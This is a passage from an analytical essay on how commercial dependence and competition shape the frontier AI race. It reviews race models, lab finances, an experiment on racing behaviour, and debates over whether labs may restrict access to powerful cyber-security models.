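The formula above considers only the leader's closest rival, but Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model a race in which the total number of firms matters. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. If renting keeps a potential entrant out, this model implies a slower and safer race.

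Firms in the model may keep racing even when they expect powerful AI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, and racing at least gives them a chance of winning. Renting another firm's AI would let a firm profit from AI without racing, though it wouldn't protect the firm from a catastrophe. That profit could be enough to keep a firm with a poor chance of winning out of the race.

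Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because each can spend more on both speed and safety. Customers' payments might have the same effect, depending on how labs spend the money. The only lab for which there is a figure is Anthropic, which said that safety work took a small share, about 6%, of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*).

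Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up the race. Three labs each divide their computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

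Three racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow the research limit that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. Removing the contest alone closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk, or 69% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest's share is smaller if the labs first have to take account of the harm they could do to each other. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65% when the full-speed risk is 75% and 44% when it is 25%.

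These figures shouldn't count as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to put half their computing power into research. The common limit is also more drastic than "pacing" suggests. By the paper's formula for arrival dates, arrival after 69 months requires labs to cut research from 50% of their computing power to about 0.06%. They would almost stop research at first, though even this share would eventually support a lot of it because computing power doubles every six months in the model.

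In Gan's model too, each lab races harder when there are more labs, because it bears a smaller share of the total risk and has more competitors for the prize. Renting a model would slow the race if it kept an application firm from becoming a fourth lab, but would have no effect if the firm was never going to become one. The model can't show the effect of a weak entrant dropping out, because it gives every lab an equal start.

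### Where the customers' money goes

Serving customers takes computing power away from research, so selling access could slow a lab down. By Gan's formula, a lab that cut research from 50% to 40% of its computing power in order to serve more customers would finish in about 19.3 months instead of 18. But the extra sales could pay for more chips. If they gave the lab 25% more computing power throughout, it would do as much research as before and finish in 18 months. With more than that, selling access would speed the lab up.

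Anthropic's sales already cover its computing costs. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express. It had also raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures from the prospectus for its planned share sale, quoted by the AI newsletter thezvi. Anthropic could therefore keep training models for some time if sales fell, but investors supplied that money partly because they expected sales to grow.

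Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to meet its spending commitments. Its contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could total $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Spread over ten years, that is about $81 billion a year, compared with third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year. Some of the contracts are conditional or can end early, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. A lab in this position can't easily afford a long pause, because it would still have to pay for much of the computing power.

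Anthropic's shareholders will have less direct control than they would at most companies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, but neither arrangement reduces its computing costs.

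It is unclear how much of this money comes from application firms, because Anthropic also sells subscriptions and many companies buy Claude for their own staff. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much slower Anthropic would grow if firms like Cursor stopped buying Claude.

Labs may also be racing for reasons that have little to do with application firms. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models build their successors, and its prospectus claims that the company will lose to its competitors otherwise. A lab with this view would keep racing even without sales to application firms, as long as it could raise money elsewhere.

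### Whether a larger prize makes labs take more risk

A larger prize doesn't necessarily make labs less careful, because a disaster would destroy it too, but it can if only the winner gains. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, suppose winning safely brings 1 and losing to a safe rival brings 0.2, which is an enmity of 0.8. If sales to application firms double the winner's payoff and add nothing to the loser's, enmity rises to 0.9, and the leader's safety level in the first example falls from 0.125 to about 0.111.

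The effect reverses when the labs split the sales. If the same extra sales bring 0.6 to the winner and 0.4 to the loser, winning is worth 1.6 and losing 0.6. Enmity falls to about 0.63, and the leader's safety level rises to 0.16. Application firms that buy from more than one lab could therefore make the race safer by continuing to pay the lab in second place.

Gan's results suggest that the contest among labs could matter more than this. At full speed, another month of delay would lower the model's cumulative risk measure by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for harm to other labs would lead a lab to reject a month's delay only if it lowered the measure by less than 0.0075, so the desire to win must account for the rest of the lab's reluctance to delay. This follows from the assumption that labs choose to put half their computing power into research. If real labs race for other reasons, such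 as national security or their founders' ambitions, the commercial prize matters less.

### Competition from open models

Application firms can also use open-weight models, and people concerned about AI risk disagree about how these affect the race. One argument is that they slow it by making closed models less profitable. Suppose a lab's closed model is worth $6 a day to each customer, and the best open model is free and worth $4 a day. Customers will pay up to $2 a day for the closed model. If the lab trains a model worth $8 a day, it can charge $4, so the upgrade adds $2 a day in revenue per customer. The upgrade would add the same amount if the open model were worth $5 a day.

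The lab has less reason to pay for the upgrade if a better open model is on its way. Once an open model worth $7 comes out, the lab's old model earns nothing and its upgraded one earns $1 a day, so the upgrade adds only $1 a day.

This calculation assumes that there is only one closed lab, that all customers value the models equally, and that nobody can use an open model to train a better closed one. The last assumption is probably the weakest. A company that is far behind can learn from published weights and may then decide it has a chance of catching up. A government might do the same, and would care less about falling prices. Founders are often overconfident, so they may keep racing long after expected profits have fallen.

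A lab with large fixed costs might also upgrade faster, even though the upgrade adds less. Without the upgrade, the lab in the example would earn nothing after the $7 open model came out. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that open models are about four months behind closed ones. If customers paid only for a closed model's advantage over open ones, a lab that did not upgrade its model for four months could no longer charge extra for it.

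Gan finds that open source would slow labs to the pace of the common limit, but only if every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to danger, so each would take the full risk into account. Gan notes that actual releases come late, omit some of the research and also reach foreign competitors. An application firm that moves its work to an open-weight model doesn't make the leading labs publish anything, so the result has little relevance to dependence as it exists now.

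### What labs know about each other

A lab has to release a model before application firms can rent it, and competitors can then see how good it is. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why this could matter. In the paper's theoretical model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

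If the risk is low enough, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety is. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so the firms might race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do.

The reward for newer models affects how much risk the firms will accept. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by about 10%, and the same from its competitor lowers that profit by 6%. If both race, their profits grow by about 4% a year. If safety advances at half that speed and both firms develop no faster, profits grow by 2%. Racing would then be better for both only if the risk of disaster was below about 2% a year.

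Now suppose buyers start paying more for the newest models, so that a firm's own development adds 14%. Profits would grow by 8% a year in a race and 4% at the slower pace, and the firms would do better by racing at any risk below about 4%. Buyers who reward new capabilities could therefore prolong a race without wanting to. The calculation compares only cases in which both firms make the same choice, so one firm might still gain by departing from a pace that suits them both.

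Secrecy makes breaking away more attractive. In another version of the model, a firm can't see its competitor's new capabilities until the competitor deploys them. The longer a firm waits to deploy, the larger the lead it can build before its competitor responds. Labs that depend on API sales have a reason to deploy models soon after training them, which could make restraint easier to sustain. The effect would be weaker for models that a lab mainly uses to speed up its own research.

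In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, disasters become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The teams choose their safety levels only once, so when a leader learns that a rival is close, it cuts safety and cannot restore it later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can slow down again if the other does. Labs release several AI models a year, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's setup better, but a race for one decisive breakthrough might be closer to Armstrong and colleagues'.

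### An experiment with people in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they can watch a competitor. It analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

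The experiment supported neither of the main hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The paper's title is based on analyses the researchers had not planned.

The clearest result of these analyses is that players tended to follow their opponents. When two players were level and one had chosen Safe in the last round, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (p = 0.002). This would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

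The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn an even chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

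If labs behaved like these players, dependence could affect safety by changing how far apart they are. A lab that rents a competitor's model to speed up its engineers doesn't fall as far behind, and might therefore take fewer risks. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader would cut its own safety work as its lead shrank. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, because its players were individuals who risked only their own winnings, while a frontier lab's mistakes could harm everyone.

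Players could also see whether their opponents had chosen Safe or Unsafe. Real labs can see when a competitor releases a model, but they know much less about how carefully the competitor tested it. A lab might take a fast release as a sign that the competitor tested less carefully, and respond by doing the same.

### What buyers pay for

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's account of the prospectus. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, gives a similar figure and says new models seem key to growth.

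How much revenue Anthropic would lose by waiting six months to release a model depends on how many customers would leave for another lab. The 80% figure doesn't measure this, because it is based on the age of the models. When a lab releases a new version, many customers upgrade, as two thirds of the teams in Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey had done. If the new version had come later, many would have kept paying for the old one.

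Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is more informative. Its revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI, so quarterly growth fell from about 147% to 45%. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to Claude's quality relative to its competitors, saying that users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Daily use of OpenAI's Codex rose tenfold from early August, according to Hindustan Times.

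Some of the slowdown could have other causes. Companies began to watch their AI spending more closely and limit what their engineers could use. The prospectus also mentions seasonal changes in demand, although The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) notes that these are unusual for a company growing so fast. The slowdown is still consistent with buyers moving some of their spending soon after another lab pulls ahead. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage, so buyers can do this without waiting for a subscription to end.

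Buyers also respond to price, and the labs cut their prices in 2026. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. The same article cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. At that price, usage has to grow 34-fold to keep revenue the same.

Falling prices could speed up the race or slow it down. They shorten the time in which a lab can charge extra for a new model, which gives it a reason to release the next one sooner. They could also leave labs less money for training, although Morningstar's Malik Ahmed Khan thinks total spending on AI would not shrink even after a 90% price cut if usage kept growing at its current pace.

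### Whether buyers would wait for a safer model

Anthropic told investors that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, Wang and Soni report. According to Yeni Şafak, it also warned that its models might improve more slowly than those of competitors that take fewer precautions. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that Anthropic has already lost customers because of its precautions.

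Application firms have a reason to pay for safety that protects their own products, but less reason to pay to reduce catastrophic risk. A startup that chose a weaker model from a more cautious lab would bear all the losses from a worse product, while everyone, including its competitors, would share the benefit of a slower race. Only the largest customers buy enough to have any hope of changing a lab's release schedule.

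The labs delayed some of their work in 2026, but nobody seems to have published evidence of how buyers responded. Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns while demand for Claude was growing, according to The Indian Express's report on its prospectus. The delay was a real sacrifice for safety, but it wouldn't affect sales until customers noticed that the model was late, and even then they might not know the reason.

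The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June is the closest thing to a test of whether customers leave a lab that holds back a model. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway dipped only slightly, so buyers may tolerate a short delay. But they could still use Claude Opus 4.8, and the withdrawal was due to a government order rather than the lab's own caution. Customers who expected a lab to hold back its best models regularly might be quicker to build their products around another lab's models.

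A lab that wants to slow down has a strong commercial reason to do it jointly with the others. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but won't slow development on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about acting alone because, in their model, when one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only part of the way.

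If all the leading labs delayed their next models together, an application firm would have no better closed model to move to, so each lab would lose few customers. Open-weight models would still put pressure on the labs' prices. If open-weight models are about four months behind and their developers kept improving them, a joint delay longer than that would give application firms a reason to switch.

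## Whether suppliers should be free to refuse or limit access

A lab that withholds an AI model able to break into computers protects people whom criminals would have attacked with it. If the lab also sells security software, the same decision may deny a competitor the best available model. The lab may have wanted both effects, so asking what it intended won't always settle the matter. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous hacking capabilities while keeping those capabilities from criminals.

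### Who received the restricted models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

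Several partners competed with Anthropic, so it did not keep Mythos from all its rivals. Google and Amazon sell their own models, Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software. But the partners Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI was not on the partner list. *Cut Off*, Leicht's essay on access to AI, describes how security startups and allied governments found only a small selection of American corporations on the list.

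In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting by potential harm is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, but it favours established companies, since a startup with 200 customers is unlikely to qualify however careful it is.

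By then Anthropic had its own security product, Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. On 21 August Anthropic moved these scans to Mythos 5, while its partners' products using the model were still "coming soon" (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). Anthropic said the risk is much lower when users receive only a patch or an alert and can't instruct the model themselves. That is a good reason to allow such products, but it applies equally to partners' products that work the same way, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic's own came first. The partners may have needed more time.

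OpenAI restricted some of Astra's functions instead of the whole model. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, and the company limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name them, according to Fortune (2026), so outsiders can't check whether it excluded competitors. It planned to widen access next through Daybreak Blue, a tier for approved defenders (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

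OpenAI also had a commercial interest. Fortune reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and the company uses the name Daybreak for both its own security products and its access tiers. In June, the terms for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, barred firms with trusted access from using it for "downstream product traffic" (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*). A security startup could protect its own systems with the model but couldn't sell a product that ran on it. Selected partners had another route to using OpenAI's models in products. Cisco, for example, was exploring how to integrate OpenAI's advanced cyber models with its products, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

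### How exclusive access shifts sales

Besanson extends the service-gap model to cover this kind of restriction, using two measures. The tier gap, τ, is how much more capable the restricted model is than the best generally available one, as a fraction of the restricted model's capability. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who can't get the restricted model. The lab's gain from weakening its rivals rises with τ if the lab excludes any paying customers, and rises with κ if the restricted model is more capable than the generally available one.

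In Besanson's proof, the lab's own application and its partners receive service worth q(1 + τ), and everyone else receives q. The table applies this to the market in the earlier example, where the lab's application has half the customers, four rivals have 10% each, and the model accounts for 80% of a product's quality. It sets q to 1 and τ to 0.3, and holds prices and the rivals' own effort fixed.

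| Who gets the stronger model | Lab's application | Each admitted rival | Each excluded rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50.0% | – | 10.0% |
| The lab and all four rivals | 51.1% | 10.2% | – |
| The lab and two rivals | 53.4% | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| The lab only | 56.0% | – | 8.8% |

The two rivals admitted to the programme benefit when the other two are excluded, so they have little reason to ask the lab to widen it.

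The proof leaves out the extra fee that an excluded rival would have paid for the stronger model. With the earlier example's margin of 2, shutting out two rivals earns the lab about 0.047, or 0.023 per rival. The ordinary access fee in that example was 0.35, so if each rival would pay 7% more for the stronger model, the lab would do better to sell it to them. Exclusion is therefore less commercially attractive than the proof implies, unless the lab's own application is very profitable.

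Besanson suggests that regulators look more closely when τ × κ exceeds 0.2. For Mythos, the paper puts τ at 0.25 to 0.40 and κ at 0.95, for a product of 0.24 to 0.38. By Besanson's own definition, κ should be above 0.999, because Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and only a few dozen had access. It would still be above 0.999 after the June expansion to about 200 organisations, so κ barely changes as a programme grows. Most of those customers have no use for a hacking model, so a better measure would count only firms with a legitimate need for one. If 60 of 100 security companies lacked access and τ was 0.3, the product would be 0.18, just under the threshold.

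An advantage from exclusive access may last longer than one from giving rivals slower service. A buyer with slow service can switch to another lab's public model that is about as good, but it can't buy a capability that no one sells. In Besanson's model, the advantage lasts until the lab releases the stronger AI model.

In practice, another lab can end it sooner by catching up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Weeks later, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Anthropic has also cut its price by 68%, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to a starting price of $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

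Besanson adds a condition under which restricting access benefits society. In simplified form, it is

E × G > L

where E is the expected harm from an unrestricted release, G is the fraction of it that the restriction prevents, and L is what excluded customers and their users lose. If E is $1 billion, G is 0.6 and L is $200 million, the restriction prevents $600 million of harm and is worthwhile. Suppose someone then publishes an equally capable open-weight model, and G falls to 0.1. The restriction now prevents only $100 million of harm and costs more than it saves, but the lab may still profit from it. The condition also applies to each excluded firm. Turning away a security company that would have used the model safely adds to L and does nothing for G.

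### The case for neutrality rules

Ramzanali and Wheeler object to labs using control of the model to hold back competing applications, as internet providers once blocked or slowed rival voice and video services, though they don't object to labs selling applications. Governments required railroads, and later telegraph and telephone companies, to serve customers without discrimination, and Ramzanali and Wheeler want the same principle for AI models.

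Ramzanali and Rajan turn this into a draft law. Under their draft, a lab could not discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers, including its own applications, in price, speed, reliability or access to model versions. It could not charge a customer for switching or for using several labs' models, or use a customer's private business information to compete with that customer. It would have to publish its prices and its policies on denying service. It could still charge more for faster or better service, as long as the tiers didn't discriminate unreasonably.

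The proposal makes exceptions for companies controlled by foreign adversaries, for sanctions and legal orders, and for fraud and security risks. The last exception needs redrafting because the sample text, read literally, says that labs don't have to protect against malicious activity. The paper clearly means that labs may refuse service to protect against it.

Besanson would regulate fewer labs and tolerate small differences in service. The rules would cover only labs that compete with their customers across several products, whose customers depend on them and face high switching costs, and that have measurably discriminated. These labs would have to:

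- give outside applications roughly the same service as their own;
- keep records of how their assistants choose between their own tools and other companies';
- offer fair and non-discriminatory terms;
- justify any restricted tier.

The fourth duty, the one that applies to Glasswing, would require the lab to publish its reasons in advance, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and state the technical conditions for a wider release. Besanson thinks Glasswing met these requirements, partly because its partners included Google and Microsoft. This seems generous. Anthropic tied a wider release to better safeguards but didn't say how good they had to be. In June, when the programme had about 200 organisations, it also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such capabilities.

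Waiting for proof of discrimination also risks acting too late. Stucke and Ezrachi argue from the history of the large technology platforms that weak or late antitrust enforcement does not restore competition, and that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. Their argument favours Ramzanali and Rajan's rule, which would apply to every lab from the start.

### The case for letting labs choose

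Preventing misuse is the best reason to let labs refuse or limit access, and the neutrality proposals allow for it in principle. The disagreement is about how much proof a lab needs before it acts. A lab may want to cut off a suspicious customer within hours, before it can show that the customer did anything wrong. If a court could later call this unreasonable discrimination, the lab might hesitate. A published policy that allows short suspensions on suspicion would reduce the problem, if someone reviews each suspension quickly.

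Preventing distillation is harder to reconcile with neutrality, because the sample law has no explicit exception for it. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf when OpenAI was expected to buy it. The rule might therefore force labs to sell to companies that are about to join a rival lab. They could answer that a lab can limit how customers use its outputs while still supplying them, as OpenAI now does with SpaceX. Leicht reports that many employees of frontier labs think better usage policies and monitoring would largely solve the problem.

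Labs also run short of computing power. Suppose a lab's own application needs 60 units and rival applications need 40, but the lab has only 80. The lab might serve its own product in full and give its rivals 20, half of what they need. The sample law forbids favouring affiliated products in a shortage, so the lab would instead cut both by 20%, leaving 48 for its own product and 32 for the rivals. But a lab that can't reserve new capacity for its own product may buy less capacity. A shortage also can't explain every refusal. Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so letting a Fable customer use Mythos should need little extra computing power.

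Besanson accepts part of the investment argument. Requiring strictly equal service could discourage labs from building infrastructure, so the best rule allows some difference. The paper suggests a tolerance of 0.10 to 0.15 on its scale of service quality but doesn't derive this range.

Another argument for letting labs refuse or limit access is accountability, which OpenAI used when it gave notice to Cursor. If a lab is held responsible for a customer's conduct, it seems unfair to forbid the lab to drop that customer. This justifies setting conditions and dropping a customer that breaks them, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a customer that meets them all.

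Competition between labs may make a legal duty to supply unnecessary, since a firm that one lab refuses can buy from another. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a lab with the best model for a few months can do lasting damage, even if another lab then overtakes it. They call this "serial monopoly". The competition argument is convincing for most applications because the leading models are similar. It is much weaker for restricted cyber models, which firms can use only if a lab chooses to admit them.

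### What competition law requires

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers. The Supreme Court affirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) and described *Aspen Skiing* (1985) as at or near the limit of liability. In *Aspen Skiing*, a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner lift tickets even at full retail price.

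The same rule could apply to a lab that had monopoly power and gave up profitable sales to an existing customer to weaken that customer. A startup that never had access would have a weaker claim. Proving monopoly power would be difficult while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar models, though a court might treat restricted cyber models as a separate market.

EU law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. Under the *Bronner* judgment (1998), a refusal to supply is abusive if the buyer can't do business without the input, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the buyer, and the supplier has no objective justification. In *Android Auto* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice relaxed the first condition for platforms that a dominant company has developed for others to use. Google had refused to make its in-car system work with an electric-car charging app from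 the energy company Enel. The court accepted that a threat to the platform's security could justify such a refusal. An API that a lab sells to thousands of firms looks more like Google's platform than a private asset, but applying the judgment to AI models would extend it.

The EU's Digital Markets Act already bans self-preferencing and discriminatory access on the largest platforms. Ramzanali and Wheeler noted in May 2026 that the European Commission had recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services.

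The US government itself restricted access in 2026. After the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, Axios reported. Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions, which is also what application firms want from labs. The neutrality proposals wouldn't help a firm that lost access this way, because they let labs comply with government orders.

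### Working through a refusal

Suppose a lab sells a code scanner that runs on its restricted model. A startup with a competing scanner applies to use the same model. The lab refuses, saying the startup's customers might use it to plan attacks.

Whether the risk of misuse by customers justifies a refusal depends on how the startup's product works. The danger is real if customers can type any instruction they like. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. The startup could therefore redesign its scanner to return only a list of flaws and suggested patches. If the lab still refused, and its own scanner worked the same way, misuse by customers would no longer explain the refusal.

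If the lab published its criteria before the startup applied, it couldn't make up a reason for its decision afterwards. Anthropic's current rules are detailed. For example, a penetration-testing firm without recognised industry credentials needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. But Anthropic published these rules in October 2026, six months after it chose the first Glasswing partners.

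The lab should apply the same rules to its own scanner, competitors and other applicants, and give competitors access at the same time as its scanner. If it admitted 45 of 50 non-competing applicants (90%) but only 3 of 10 competitors with equally good security, it would need to explain the difference, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

There is a little evidence of this kind about Anthropic. Cycode, which sells code-security tools, says Anthropic admitted it to the programme. But approval covers only internal use by default, and a firm needs separate approval for each product it offers to customers.

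An outside reviewer would need to see the rejected applications as well as the rules. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for its highest tier, so it can check the company's judgement. But Leicht warns that the government might use control over access to gain leverage in trade or diplomacy, so a foreign startup might not consider it impartial. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body could eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals.

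Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It aims to decide within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle tier, where high demand has caused delays. It can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Delay can do as much harm as refusal. A startup that lost 5% of its customers each month without the model would lose about 26% in six months, and many of them might not return.

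The best evidence that a lab is limiting access for safety rather than to hurt competitors is probably that it applies the same limits to its own product. A lab can write neutral-sounding criteria that exclude its competitors, but it loses sales if it keeps its own scanner off the restricted model until its competitors' scanners are ready.

### How a duty to supply would affect safety spending

A duty to supply could raise or lower the buyer's safety spending, depending on whether the buyer has to qualify for access. Suppose a lab's security requirements would cost a startup $200,000 a year, and access would bring it $500,000 a year, not counting that cost. The startup has to spend the $200,000 before it applies.

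| Rule | Startup's expected gain from meeting the requirements |
|---|---|
| The lab may refuse anyone, and admits 30% of firms that qualify | −$50,000 |
| The lab must admit every firm that qualifies | +$300,000 |
| The lab must admit everyone | −$200,000 |

The startup pays for the security measures only under the second rule. If the lab can refuse access for any reason, the money is too likely to be wasted, and if the lab must admit everyone, the startup gets the same access without paying. Some firms would still pay under the other rules to protect their own systems or reputation.

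A lab can refuse customers to avoid spending money on safeguards. A duty to supply would take away that option, so the lab would probably spend more on vetting customers, monitoring them and blocking dangerous requests. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5, which passed high-risk security requests to a weaker model. Anthropic told Axios that the blocks were deliberately conservative and would also catch some of customers' legitimate work.

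A lab could avoid the duty not to discriminate between customers by selling the model to none of them, and it could still use the model itself. Security teams would then lose the head start that Glasswing gave some of them.

Equal pricing could also weaken a customer's incentive to be safe. Suppose one customer's use of the model exposes the lab to an expected $10,000 a year in legal claims, and another's to $60,000. If the lab must charge both the same, the riskier customer saves nothing on its access fee by becoming safer. Tsoy's result that moving liability to the supplier leaves safety spending unchanged depends on the supplier being able to pass the cost of claims on to the customer. Ramzanali and Rajan's rule might allow a surcharge for measured risk, since it forbids only unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. A regulator would have to check that the lab based the surcharge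 on risk and did not set it to burden a competitor.
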